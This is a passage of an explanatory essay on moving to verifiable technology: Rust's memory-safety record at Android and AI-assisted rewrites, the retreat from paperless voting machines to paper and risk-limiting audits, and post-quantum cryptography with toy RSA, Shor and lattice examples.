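Like the Astrée analyser, the compiler errs on the side of caution and rejects some programs that would have worked. Programmers must also call old C code and control hardware, which the compiler cannot check. For such cases they can mark a block `unsafe`, which allows a few extra operations, such as following an unchecked pointer, and leaves the other checks in place. They are then responsible for the safety of those operations. They usually keep such blocks small and wrap them in functions that ordinary code cannot misuse.

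A mistake inside the wrapper can still affect the ordinary code around it. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, November 2026) describes several cases that Microsoft researchers found in Rust's standard library using an AI scanner. The library's programmers had wrongly assumed that certain code would not panic, that user-supplied functions would be correct, or that the underlying system would behave as expected.

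The compiler has flaws too, as *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in December. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-line program with no unsafe code that reads freed memory. Rust's guarantee therefore depends on a compiler and a library that people are still correcting. But these are much smaller than all the programs that rely on them combined, and one correction benefits every program rebuilt with it.

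### What Google found in Android

The best evidence on whether this works in practice comes from Android, Google's operating system for phones. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory errors fell below 20 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 about five years later (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share did not fall simply because other kinds of bug became more common.

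Rust can't account for all of that decline. Google's count had already fallen to 85 in 2022, when Rust was still a minor part of new Android code. Programmers were also writing in Java and Kotlin, which are memory-safe, and Google was improving its testing and its defences against exploitation.

Vander Stoep's direct comparison of the languages is more informative. His figures on reviews and *rollbacks* (withdrawals of changes that caused trouble) cover only changes by Google's own Android developers, many of whom write both languages. He also compared changes of similar size.

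| Measure | Rust compared with C++ | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines | 0.2, against about 1,000 for C and C++ | Rust code is younger and does different jobs |
| Rollbacks of medium and large changes | About a quarter as many | New components have less old code to disrupt |
| Time in code review | About 25% less | Rust's users may be keener or more skilled |
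| Revisions before acceptance | About 20% fewer | The same |

The Rust density in the first row is based on one flaw in about 5 million lines of code. Google caught the flaw, a buffer overflow in unsafe code in the image decoder CrabbyAVIF, before any public release. The density for C and C++ is 5,000 times higher, which Vander Stoep cautiously reports as more than 1,000. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this wide. With one flaw observed, the true Rust rate could plausibly be as high as 1.1 per million lines, still about 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++.

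Confounding is a more serious problem, because nobody assigned components to languages at random. Android's older C and C++ code includes media decoders and wireless software, which are unusually exposed to attack, and researchers have had many more years to examine it. But some of Android's Rust code is also security-critical, so the comparison may not entirely favour Rust. Even if these differences made the Rust code look ten times safer than it is, the remaining factor would be in the hundreds. We also know how the compiler prevents these errors, so the evidence is not only statistical.

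The figures for rollbacks and reviews are weaker evidence. The differences are small enough that the choice of projects could explain much of them, and the mechanism is less clear. Google has also invested heavily in Rust, and Vander Stoep's charts give no absolute rates that an outsider could check. A fairer test would have teams write the same randomly chosen components in both languages, but few companies would pay to build everything twice.

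About 4 per cent of Android's Rust code, some 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines were as error-prone as C, we would expect about 200 vulnerabilities in them, but Google had found one. Vander Stoep suggests that the checks that remain in unsafe blocks and the extra attention reviewers give to such code may explain the difference.

The productivity figures help explain why industries switch, even if they are exaggerated. Google says it adopted Rust for security, but managers who believe that Rust code also needs fewer rollbacks have a commercial reason to keep using it. By 2025, Google's developers were adding slightly more lines of Rust than C++ to Android, net of deletions. That is close to replacing C++ in new work, though deleting old C++ also lowers the C++ figure.

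### Why new code matters most

Android still contains a great deal of C and C++, so the fall in its vulnerabilities seems surprising. It makes sense if maintainers steadily find and fix the old bugs. Let *B* be the number of undiscovered memory bugs, *p* the fraction that maintainers fix each year and *n* the number that new code adds. A year later the number is

(1 − *p*)*B* + *n*,

which settles at *n*/*p*. If maintainers fix a fifth of the bugs each year and new code adds 200, a system with 1,000 bugs stays at 1,000 indefinitely.

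If the programmers write all new code in a memory-safe language and leave the old code alone, the number of bugs falls to 328 after five years and 107 after ten. If they instead keep writing new code in C but replace 5 per cent of the old code each year, they still have 876 bugs after five years and never get below 833.

The assumption that a fifth of the remaining vulnerabilities are fixed each year is plausible. At that rate, five-year-old code would have about three times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code, and Google estimated in 2024 that it had between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer. But the rate will probably fall over time, since the common bugs are fixed first.

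AI has changed this rate too. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two tools that Google uses to find vulnerabilities in the part of its Chrome browser that runs JavaScript: a *fuzzer*, which generates huge numbers of inputs and watches for failures, and an AI system. Google had already fuzzed this code for years. In six months, the fuzzer found 37 vulnerabilities and the AI system found 45. Only a quarter of the bugs were found by both, though the overlap was nearer 60 per cent in a separate experiment.

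Faster discovery shortens the life of old bugs if maintainers are the ones who find them. Attackers have similar tools, and a fix protects nobody until users install it. An old codebase with few maintainers may therefore become more dangerous as its bugs become easier to find. Writing only the new parts of such a codebase in Rust may not be enough.

### Government pressure

The National Security Agency (NSA) recommended memory-safe languages in November 2022. In December 2023 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA and several foreign partners asked software makers to publish plans for the transition, and two months later the White House also urged the change in *Back to the Building Blocks*. In October 2024 CISA and the FBI asked makers of existing products in unsafe languages to publish a plan by the start of 2026. All of this was guidance, with no penalty for companies that ignored it.

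The leading adopters moved before the government documents appeared. Google announced Rust support in Android in April 2021. In September 2022 Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said the industry should stop starting projects in C and C++. The government documents drew on data from these companies, so they can hardly have caused the companies' decisions. They may have helped security staff at other organizations persuade their managers, but that is difficult to measure.

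Their effect is easier to see among the defenders of C++. Bjarne Stroustrup, who created the language, answered the NSA's paper by urging the C++ standards committee to take safety seriously, and he later proposed sets of enforceable rules called *profiles*. This looks like the sailing-ship effect. The government also funds research directly through DARPA's TRACTOR programme (Translating All C to Rust), which Arvinte and Cornelius work on at Intel.

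Rust spread without a legal mandate, because companies that wrote much of their own software suffered some of the harm from its flaws and had a practical alternative. Ada lost despite having a mandate, which suggests that regulation does not decide which languages are widely adopted.

### Cheaper translation in 2026

Until recently, rewriting a large working program was usually a bad idea. It took years, and the old program kept changing in the meantime. Mechanical translators could turn C into Rust, but they kept C's unchecked pointers and put most of the code in unsafe blocks, so the result was little safer.

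Google used its Gemini model to rewrite giflib, a C library for reading and writing GIF images, in Rust. The aim was to reduce memory-safety vulnerabilities, according to Google's *Scaling Memory Safety*. The fullest account is a Taiwanese news report, *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* (何, 2026). The library has only about 3,000 lines. Gemini translated them, and engineers corrected the translation's handling of ownership and its connections to existing C programs. They kept the library's function names so that other programs could use the new version without changes.

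The engineers then had to show that the two versions behaved alike. They ran both on more than 30 million real GIF files and required identical images. They also used *differential fuzzing*, in which a fuzzer feeds the same generated input to both programs and reports any difference in their results. After six days and 200 million runs, the fuzzing revealed two bugs in the original C code. One was a decompression error in an unusual case. The other was a write past the end of a buffer, which an earlier fix had introduced.

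Google was already running the Rust version when an outside researcher later reported the overflow publicly, but Debian's *CVE-2026-26740* lists three releases of that operating system as still vulnerable.

This method avoids one of the main difficulties of formal verification, writing a specification, because the old program serves as one. However, the comparison covers only the inputs that someone tried, and a faithful translation will preserve any mistake in the old program's logic. In *SafeTrans*, Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues (2026) translated 2,653 C programs and found that some kinds of vulnerability persisted in the Rust versions. Their best model, GPT-4o, is now old, so its 80 per cent success rate is a poor guide to how current models would perform, but a better translator would still preserve logical mistakes.

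The new giflib ran about as fast as the old one. Google also removed the *sandbox*, a barrier that had confined the C version in case an attacker took it over, and this made the slowest requests faster. This is an unusually clear case of an analyzable component replacing both an opaque one and its safeguard. Removing a safeguard carries some risk, since another safeguard, a hardened memory allocator, had made the overflow in CrabbyAVIF harmless.

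Larger rewrites followed. AI agents moved the 535,000 lines of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from Zig, a language without Rust's guarantees, to Rust in 11 days, according to Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026). Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had a safety motive. He noted that many of Bun's bugs were use-after-free and similar errors, which the Rust compiler would reject (quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*). Anthropic owns Bun, and Bun (2026) discloses that Sumner used an unreleased Claude model for much of the work, so the rewrite was also an advertisement for Claude.

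InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub moved more than 800,000 lines of its Copilot coding assistant to Rust in about 14.5 weeks. The project is evidence that rewriting code has become easy. It isn't evidence that GitHub wanted memory safety, because the original was in TypeScript, which is already memory-safe.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, doubts that the cost of writing the code was ever the main obstacle. Two AI-assisted versions of curl in Rust appeared in 2026, one at a claimed cost of $8,600. Stenberg (2026), in *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, points out that the AI could learn from curl's public code and check its work against thousands of existing tests. He thinks curl's value lies in years of decisions and user feedback. A copy inherits many of those decisions, but somebody must still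 maintain it and persuade users to trust it. IFP, a Washington think tank that wants key open-source libraries translated with AI, likewise expects human review to take longer than translation.

Companies also need tools that work with their existing systems. In September 2026 a Microsoft engineer announced in the Rust Foundation's *Rust Is Tier-1 Language at Microsoft* that Rust had the same internal status as C++, C# and TypeScript. Teams that choose it get approved compilers, debugging tools and a standard route through Microsoft's security requirements. Microsoft is also connecting Rust to the part of its C++ compiler that produces machine code, so that features built for C++ on Windows also work for Rust. This reduces lock-in because Rust users benefit from investment in C++. Microsoft did not order anyone to switch, and C++ still dominates at the company.

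### Objections to the switch

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, accepts Rust but warns that it won't fix errors of logic. Programs in Rust and Ada have detected errors and still failed because nobody had planned a sensible response. In November 2025 a Rust program at Cloudflare, a company that handles much of the web's traffic, received a configuration file with more entries than it allowed. The program detected the excess and crashed, and many websites were unavailable for hours. In 1996 Ada software in the guidance units of the first Ariane 5 rocket detected a number too large to convert and shut the units down, which destroyed the rocket.

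A rewrite can also introduce new mistakes. Ubuntu, a popular form of Linux, has adopted Rust versions of basic commands, and Botmonster Tech counts 44 security advisories for them, none involving memory errors. The C versions had been used for decades and had relatively few known vulnerabilities, so the change may have made these commands less secure for a time, as Downer's argument about service records would predict. A better candidate for replacement is code like giflib, which processes files from strangers and has a history of memory errors.

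Defenders of Rust reply that memory errors deserve priority even when other bugs are more numerous. An attacker can often use a memory error to take control of a whole program and get past its other defences, whereas an unexpected panic usually only stops the program. Openwall (2026) describes an AI-assisted audit of Rust software that confirmed 63 findings, including panics, and concludes that Rust removes many memory errors but not security bugs in general. Programmers would need full proofs of what their software does to rule out the other security bugs too.

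Most old C will also remain. Linux, Windows, Android and Git are adding Rust around their existing code, and they have not yet changed that policy even though translating C into Rust now takes less work. Calculations comparing new and old code suggest that keeping the old C is less of a failure than it looks, provided that somebody keeps repairing it.

*Microsoft élève Rust au rang de langage de premier plan* notes that Stroustrup disputes the claim that safety requires leaving C++. There is good evidence that adding protections to existing C++ code works against overflows. In 2024 Google reported that it had added bounds checks to the standard C++ library across hundreds of millions of lines of its code, which slowed the code by an average of 0.3 per cent and uncovered more than 1,000 bugs. Rewriting that much code would have taken longer.

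Protection against use-after-free bugs is harder to add to existing C++ code. To reject these bugs, a compiler needs information about which part of a program owns each piece of memory and how long every reference will last, and ordinary C++ code does not record this. Programmers could add the information, but they would then have to restructure much of their code, which is a large part of the work of moving to Rust. In 2020 Google found that use-after-free accounted for about half of the serious memory bugs in Chrome, so bounds checks alone would have left many of those bugs in place.

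## Voting machines without paper

After 2002 many American states bought voting machines that stored votes only in computer memory. Critics had no proof that these machines had changed the result of an election, but they complained that nobody could detect it if one did. Companies adopted Rust partly because its compiler could rule out errors before a program ran, whereas critics of the voting machines mostly gave up on showing that the software was correct. Germany and the Netherlands later went back to paper ballots, and so did nearly all of the United States. American election offices still count most ballots with software that nobody has proved correct, but they can now check its totals against the paper ballots.

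### How the machines recorded votes

In *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System* (2004), Kohno, Stubblefield and their co-authors studied a common model, the Diebold AccuVote-TS. The voter inserts a smartcard provided by a poll worker, touches names on the screen, then checks and confirms a summary. The software writes the choices to a removable memory card, keeps a backup in the machine and cancels the smartcard. When the polls close, the machine writes its results to the memory card, and officials carry the card to a central computer or send the results over a network.

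The same software displays the summary and stores the vote, so it could show one name and record another. The backup helps if a memory card fails, but not if the software writes the wrong name to both copies. In a recount, officials can only read the same memory again. A bank's customers can catch its errors by comparing their statements with their own receipts. Voters can't check their stored votes this way, because a secret ballot requires that nobody be able to connect a stored vote with the person who cast it.

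Paperless voting machines spread because an older technology, the punch-card ballot, had failed. Punch cards caused weeks of dispute in Florida after the presidential election of 2000, and Congress responded with the Help America Vote Act of 2002. The act provided more than $3 billion for elections, according to NPR's *Replacing aging U.S. voting equipment will take years and billions of dollars* (2026). It also phased out punch cards and lever machines, and many states bought touchscreens to replace them, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Around 2014, a quarter of American voters still lived in places with paperless equipment. Lever machines hadn't kept a record of individual ballots either, but they had to be tampered with one at a time, while one altered program could affect every touchscreen that ran it.

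### What the investigations found

Kohno and colleagues read all 49,609 lines of Diebold's source code, which had appeared on the internet. The smartcards used no cryptography, so a voter could program a card at home and vote many times. Poll workers who counted the people who came in would notice the extra votes, but could not tell which ones were false. The machine also stored each vote by the candidate's position in a list, so anyone who reordered the names in an unprotected file could give one candidate's votes to another. Reviews ordered by Maryland and Ohio supported these findings, and a team working for Maryland carried out some of the attacks in a mock election.

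After researchers at Princeton built software that could steal votes on a Diebold machine, the company again defended its machines in 2006 by pointing to security seals, election procedures and testing. The researchers replied on their blog, Freedom to Tinker, that their paper had already explained why these measures would not stop the attacks. The official testing laboratories had also not thoroughly examined one part of Diebold's software, which Wagner, Jefferson and colleagues reviewed in *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuBasic Interpreter* (2006).

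In 2007 California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, had University of California researchers examine systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. The researchers got past the security of all three and found that malicious code on one Diebold machine could spread to others through the central computer. County officials objected that the researchers had the source code and faced none of the safeguards of a real election. Bowen nevertheless limited most polling places to one Diebold or Sequoia touchscreen each, mainly for disabled voters.

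In November 2006, about 18,000 ballots cast on paperless touchscreens in Sarasota County, Florida, contained no vote for Congress. That was about one in seven of the machine ballots, compared with about one in forty of the postal ballots. The Republican candidate won the district by 369 votes, but his Democratic opponent led in Sarasota by about five points. If 15,000 of the ballots with no vote for Congress should have contained one, and those votes had split as the rest of the county's did, she would have gained about 750 votes on him and won.

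The most likely explanation is bad layout. The contest shared a screen with the more prominent race for governor, so voters could easily overlook it. In two nearby counties, the race for attorney general shared a screen with the governor's race and had similarly high rates of blank votes. Experts who reviewed the source code for the state of Florida found no bug that would explain the missing votes, and federal investigators who tested the machines found no fault, though they could not rule one out. With paper ballots, officials could have checked the marks for evidence of whether the machines had lost votes or voters had left the contest blank, either by choice or because they overlooked it.

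### Software independence

In 2006 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest and John Wack of the US standards institute NIST proposed that voting systems be *software-independent*, a requirement that did not depend on finding every bug. It means that an undetected error in a system's software cannot cause an undetectable change in the result. Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, suggests testing a system by supposing that an enemy can secretly replace all its software. The system fails if the enemy could then change who wins without leaving any way to detect it.

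Paperless machines fail this test. A scanner that counts paper ballots passes, even if its software is full of errors, because people can count the same ballots by hand. Some cryptographic systems also pass, because voters can check that the count includes their votes. Rivest's maxim was "Verify the election results, not the voting system." He calls a system strongly software-independent if officials can also correct the result without holding another election, as they can with paper ballots.

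He considered other remedies. Officials could test some machines on election day, but malicious software might detect the test and record votes correctly until it ended. They could confirm that a machine was running its approved software, but the approved software might contain errors. They could also have several companies' machines record each vote, which he thought impractical and unlikely to solve the problem. If a state still wanted software-dependent machines, he thought the manufacturer should publish the code and supply a formal proof that it was correct.

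Election officials can repeat a count before anyone takes office, provided they have kept a record that the voting software could not alter, whereas makers of flight control software have to establish its quality beforehand because nobody can repeat a flight after a crash. Having time to check a result before it takes effect and having a record that the machine could not alter both matter for any plan to check the output of a machine, including an AI, instead of the machine itself.

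### How a risk-limiting audit works

Paper ballots help catch a wrong result only if someone examines them. A full hand count is usually more work than necessary, so statisticians developed the *risk-limiting audit*. Auditors examine randomly chosen ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that they will stop early when the reported result is wrong. If the reported result is wrong, an audit with a 5 per cent limit has at least a 95 per cent chance of correcting it, whatever caused the error.

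*A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) gives a method simple enough for observers to check with a pencil. Suppose there are two candidates and the reported winner leads by a margin *m*, where a 10-point lead means *m* = 0.1. In its simplest form, with a 5 per cent risk limit, the audit works as follows.

1. Set a running score *T* to 1.
2. Draw a ballot at random and read it.
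3. Multiply *T* by 1 + *m* if the vote is for the reported winner, and by 1 − *m* if it is for the loser.
4. Accept the result if *T* reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit. Otherwise draw another ballot, or give up sampling and count everything.

To see why this limits the risk, suppose the election was really a tie. Each ballot is equally likely to raise *T* by the fraction *m* or lower it by the same fraction, so the average value of *T* stays at 1. Since *T* is never negative, it can reach 20 in at most one audit out of 20. If it did so more often, those audits alone would bring the average above 1. If the reported winner actually lost, *T* tends to fall, and the chance of reaching 20 is even smaller.

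Now suppose the reported margin is correct. A fraction (1 + *m*)/2 of the ballots are for the winner, so each ballot changes the logarithm of *T* on average by

½(1 + *m*) ln(1 + *m*) + ½(1 − *m*) ln(1 − *m*) ≈ *m*²/2.

The logarithm has to rise from 0 to ln 20, which is about 3. The average number of ballots needed is therefore

*n* ≈ 2 ln 20/*m*² ≈ 6/*m*².

This gives about 600 ballots for a 10-point margin and 60,000 for a 1-point margin. The margin appears squared because a closer race has two effects. Each ballot changes *T* by less, and more of the changes cancel out because the winner's ballots outnumber the loser's by less.

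The number of ballots auditors must check hardly depends on how many were cast. Lindeman and Stark calculate that auditors could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 victory in California, where people cast 13.7 million ballots, by examining about 97 of them at a 10 per cent risk limit. Lindeman, Stark and Yates (2012) found in *BRAVO* that the median audit would need 307 ballots across 255 state presidential contests from 1992 to 2008.

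Close races need far fewer ballots if the scanner keeps a record of how it read each one. Auditors can then compare that record with the paper. Each misread ballot can change the margin by at most two votes, so if the wrong candidate won, the scanner must have misread at least a fraction *m*/2 of the ballots. The chance of drawing *n* ballots without finding a mistake is then at most

(1 − *m*/2)<sup>*n*</sup>,

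which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 6/*m*. That is 60 ballots for a 10-point margin and only 600 for a 1-point margin, plus a few more if the auditors find harmless mistakes. In 2012 no federally certified system produced the necessary records. Colorado used this kind of audit statewide in 2017.

Paper ballots allowed Georgia to check the result of a very close race in 2020. Joe Biden led there by slightly less than a quarter of a percentage point. The simpler audit would have required a sample of about a million ballots under its formula, so officials counted all five million by hand and confirmed that he had won. The Brennan Center points out that they could not have done this in 2018, when Georgia's machines were paperless.

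Every such audit relies on the paper being complete and unaltered. Lindeman and Stark warn that without good evidence of this, an audit "might be mere theater."

### Dutch, German and American routes back to paper

About nine in ten Dutch voters were using electronic machines in 2006, most of them made by the Dutch company Nedap. That October, campaigners showed on television that they could reprogram a Nedap machine and that its radio emissions could reveal how someone voted. In 2007 the government withdrew the rules under which it had approved such machines, and in May 2008 it decided to return to hand-counted paper ballots. EDRi's *No e-voting in Germany* reports that Ireland also banned electronic voting.

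About two million Germans voted on Nedap machines in the parliamentary election of 2005. Two voters challenged the use of the machines and won on the main point. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009) requires that citizens be able to check the essential steps of an election reliably and without expert knowledge. Neither official testing of the machines nor publishing their source code could make up for the lack of such a check. The court found no sign that the machines had malfunctioned or been manipulated, and it let the election result stand.

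The judges still allowed electronic voting, and gave printed records and scanned paper ballots as acceptable solutions. But their standard is stricter than Rivest's in one way. A cryptographic system may meet his standard of software independence even though most voters cannot follow the mathematics, but the court left open whether it would accept any method other than the ones it named. German authorities had little reason to buy new machines because, as the court noted, hand counting already produced a preliminary national result within hours.

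No single body in the United States could make this decision, because states and counties choose their own equipment and the federal guidelines are voluntary. According to Benlog's *A Real Shame* (2006), the committee that drafts the guidelines narrowly rejected software independence in December 2006. The committee recommended it the following year, but the federal commission did not adopt guidelines requiring auditable paper records until 2021. NPR reports that manufacturers had just begun to offer machines that meet those guidelines in 2026, when nearly every state already used paper.

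State decisions, lawsuits and money had more effect. In Marketplace's *Voting security still depends on low-tech paper trails*, Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center says the move away from paperless machines began between 2004 and 2006, but the biggest change probably came after 2016. Russian hackers attacked election systems in 2016, though there is no evidence that they altered votes. Congress provided $380 million in 2018 and $425 million in 2020, according to Verified Voting's *Costs for Replacing Voting Equipment in 2024*. In 2019 a federal judge barred Georgia from using its paperless machines after that year. Indiana, Mississippi, Tennessee and Texas passed laws setting deadlines to stop using theirs.

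| Election | Votes with a paper record | Registered voters in places with paperless machines |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 82% | 22.4% |
| 2020 | 93% | 9% |
| 2024 | About 98%, as forecast | About 1.4%, as forecast |
| 2026 | About 99%, estimated from Louisiana's share | About 1.3% |

The Brennan Center estimated the shares of votes up to 2024. The figures for voters in 2016 and 2024 come from Verified Voting, and the 2020 figure comes from Declare News' *What Is Meant by the Term 'Paper Ballots'*. The two columns do not add up to 100 per cent because people who vote by post use paper even where polling places do not.

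The last row assumes that only Louisiana still had paperless machines, as PolitiFact reported in January 2026. Louisiana had 2.73 million active registered voters in 2024, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *2024 EAVS Data Brief* (2026). The Bipartisan Policy Center's *United in Security* (2026) gives a lower figure for 2026, 96 per cent of voters. It appears to count as paperless all touchscreens that record votes directly, including some that print a record.

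Louisiana's delay shows how little pressure a voluntary guideline creates. Officials there repair voting machines with parts from broken ones, and some of the equipment is 30 years old. Hoodline (2026) reports that a local election supervisor sued the state in the spring of 2026, arguing that machines without an auditable record violate the state constitution. A similar argument succeeded in Germany 17 years earlier.

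### Accessibility, cost and unread printouts

Touchscreen machines with headphones and a keypad let many blind people vote without help for the first time. Federal law requires that disabled voters be able to vote privately and independently, and some disability organisations opposed paper requirements because a blind voter cannot read a printout. Kohno and colleagues accepted that electronic voting could greatly improve accessibility if its makers made it secure.

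The usual answer is a *ballot-marking device*, which has the same screen, headphones and keypad but prints a paper ballot for a scanner to count. A blind voter needs a second device to read the printed ballot aloud, so she has to trust software to check her vote, while a sighted voter can read the ballot directly. It is also hard to decide who should use these devices. If only disabled voters use them, an attacker can alter few votes, but in a small polling place the printed ballots may reveal who cast them. Having everyone use them makes the printed ballots less conspicuous but lets an attacker alter many more votes.

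Cost was a stronger objection to replacing all the machines than to adding paper. In 2024 Verified Voting estimated that replacing the last paperless machines would cost about $37.5 million, assuming one scanner and one ballot-marking device for each of 4,407 precincts. The Bipartisan Policy Center estimated, according to NPR, that replacing all American voting equipment with machines that meet the new guidelines would cost about $2.71 billion. That might take until the 2040s. But Congress had helped pay for the paperless machines and then helped pay to replace them. The states could have avoided much of that expense by buying scanners in the first place.

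The most serious doubt about ballot-marking devices is whether voters check the printouts. In 2020 researchers at the University of Michigan published a study of a mock election in which the devices changed one vote on every printout. Only 40 per cent of the 241 participants looked over their ballots, and 6.6 per cent told a poll worker that something was wrong. At that rate, if machines changed 1 per cent of ballots, enough to reverse a lead of just under two points, about one voter in 1,500 would report a problem.

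Officials would also have trouble interpreting the complaints, because they cannot tell whether the machine or the voter made the mistake (Stark, 2020, *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits*). An audit of such printouts can confirm that the scanner counted the paper correctly, but not that the paper shows what voters chose. Rivest had classed these devices as software-independent on the assumption that enough voters would notice errors, and suggested educating voters more if they did not. The Michigan team found that voters caught many more errors when they brought a written list of their choices and a poll worker told them to check. A simpler remedy is to have most voters mark their ballots by hand, since software then cannot change the paper record. About 69 per cent of American voters live where this is the standard method.

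Voters also cannot read the barcodes that some ballot-marking devices print for the scanner. In March 2025 President Trump issued an order against counting votes from barcodes. The Texas Tribune's *Some Texas counties replace touchscreen voting machines after Trump order* (2025) reports that at least three counties went back to hand-marked ballots in response. Georgia decided in June 2026 to postpone changes to its barcode counting until 2028 and to expand its risk-limiting audits, according to Verified Voting's *Paper Records News*. Auditors who read the printed names can catch a barcode that does not match them, but not a name that the machine changed without the voter noticing.

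## Public-key cryptography and the quantum computer

Governments and companies are replacing RSA and elliptic curves, the two main kinds of public-key cryptography, although nobody has publicly broken either at the sizes now in common use. The main reason is that in 1994 Peter Shor of Bell Labs showed mathematically that a large enough quantum computer would break both. His result is a presumptive anomaly in Constant's sense, and unlike the inventors of the turbojet, the people who acted on it wanted safety from the start. But the new schemes are younger than the old ones, and in some respects cryptographers understand them less well, so this is not a simple case of an analyzable technology replacing an opaque one.

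### What public-key cryptography does

Ordinary encryption uses one secret key to lock and unlock a message, so two people must share a key before they can write to each other. A shopper and a website that have never dealt with each other can't safely share one over a line that others can read. Public-key cryptography gives each party a pair of keys, one public and one private, and has two uses. In *key establishment*, two computers use it to agree on a secret key, then switch to ordinary encryption, which is faster. In a *digital signature*, the holder of a private key attaches a number to a document, and anyone with the public key can check it. A phone uses this to confirm that an update came from the phone's maker.

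The RSA public-key system dates from 1977. One of its inventors, Ronald Rivest, later proposed software independence for voting machines. Suppose a receiver picks the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, with the exponent 3. To send the number 4, a stranger computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to a private exponent, 7, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can calculate (3 − 1)(11 − 1) = 20 and easily find the private exponent, because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. They can then read the messages.

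RSA is secure only if it is hard to factor large numbers, typically 617 digits long, and nobody has proved that it is. People trust RSA because able researchers have tried for decades to find a fast method and have published none. Elliptic-curve cryptography depends on a different problem, the *discrete logarithm*, and people trust it for a similar reason.

### Shor's algorithm

Shor's method factors a number by finding how often a sequence repeats. Take the powers of 7 and keep only the remainders after dividing by 33:

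7, 16, 13, 25, 10, 4, 28, 31, 19, 1, 7, 16, …

The sequence repeats every ten steps. The fifth power leaves a remainder of 10, and its square, the tenth power, leaves 1. So 10² also leaves 1, which means that 10² − 1 is a multiple of 33. That number equals (10 − 1)(10 + 1), or 9 × 11. The secret primes are 3, the largest number that divides both 9 and 33, and 11, the largest that divides both 11 and 33. Sometimes the method fails, and one starts again with a number other than 7.

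An ordinary computer can't do this for a 617-digit number because the sequence is far too long. A quantum computer can hold a combination of an enormous number of exponents and compute all the remainders in one pass, but a measurement gives only one result. Shor's algorithm applies a Fourier transform before measuring, which makes results unrelated to the repeat length mostly cancel. An ordinary computer can then work out the repeat length from a few measurements.

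Factoring a 2,048-bit number instead of a 1,024-bit one takes the best published method for ordinary computers about a billion times as much work, but takes Shor's method only about eight times as much. Longer keys are therefore not a practical defence, because doubling the key length also makes RSA about eight times slower for its legitimate users. A variant of Shor's method finds discrete logarithms, so it also breaks elliptic-curve cryptography. Ordinary secret-key encryption remains usable. Regenscheid (2026), in slides for the US standards institute NIST, lists secret-key methods with at least 128 bits of security as still approved.

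Engineers could also use the theorem to calculate how large a machine an attacker would need. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated 20 million imperfect quantum bits running for eight hours. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to fewer than a million running for less than a week. Nobody had built such a machine by late October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

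### Mosca's inequality

An attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once the machine exists, a danger that the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) gives as a reason to act. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, turned this into a rule. Let *x* be the number of years data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to change systems, and *z* the years until somebody can break the old encryption. There is a problem if

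*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years and it needs 7 years to migrate to quantum-resistant encryption. A record sent on the last day before the change must stay secret until year 17. If a quantum computer breaks the old encryption before then, the hospital can't protect every record, even if it starts migrating today. A break in year 12 would make records sent between years 2 and 7 readable too soon, and a break before year 10 would also expose records sent today.

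EconoTimes reports that NIST expects adoption across deployed technology to take 10 to 20 years. With the same 10 years of secrecy, the total becomes 20 to 30 years. The inequality doesn't determine *z*, and estimates of it differ widely, but it shows why waiting for a working quantum computer would be a mistake. Signatures are less urgent because a forger needs the quantum computer at the time of the forgery, so *x* mostly doesn't matter, except in products with built-in keys that are hard to change, such as satellites.

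### Lattices, and what a reduction proves

Most of the replacements rely on equations with small errors in them. Here is a toy version, in which only the remainder after division by 17 counts:

2*x* + 7*y* ≈ 8

11*x* + 4*y* ≈ 3

The secret is *x* = 3 and *y* = 5, which would give exactly 7 and 2. The owner has published values that are each 1 too high. Anyone who ignores the errors and solves the equations gets the wrong answer, *x* = 6 and *y* = 14.

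To send the owner a bit, a stranger adds the equations and gets 13*x* + 11*y* ≈ 11. She sends this unchanged for a 0. For a 1, she adds 8, about half of 17, to the right-hand side, which makes it 2. The owner knows the true value is 9. If he receives 11, it is off by only 2, so the bit is 0. If he receives 2, it is off by about half of 17, so the bit is 1. A real sender combines a random selection from many equations. The smallest version of NIST's key-establishment standard, ML-KEM, has 512 secret numbers and uses remainders after division by 3,329.

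Finding the secret amounts to finding the point of a *lattice*, a regular grid of points, that lies closest to a given point. This is easy to do on paper in two dimensions, but nobody has published a practical method for the many hundreds of dimensions these schemes use.

In 2005 Oded Regev proved a *reduction*, which shows that a method for solving one problem could be used to solve another. He proved that an efficient method for solving random noisy equations would yield an efficient quantum method for approximately solving certain problems on every lattice, even the hardest. So randomly chosen keys can't all be weak unless a quantum computer could efficiently solve those problems on even the hardest lattices. RSA has no comparable guarantee, and some large numbers are much easier to factor than others.

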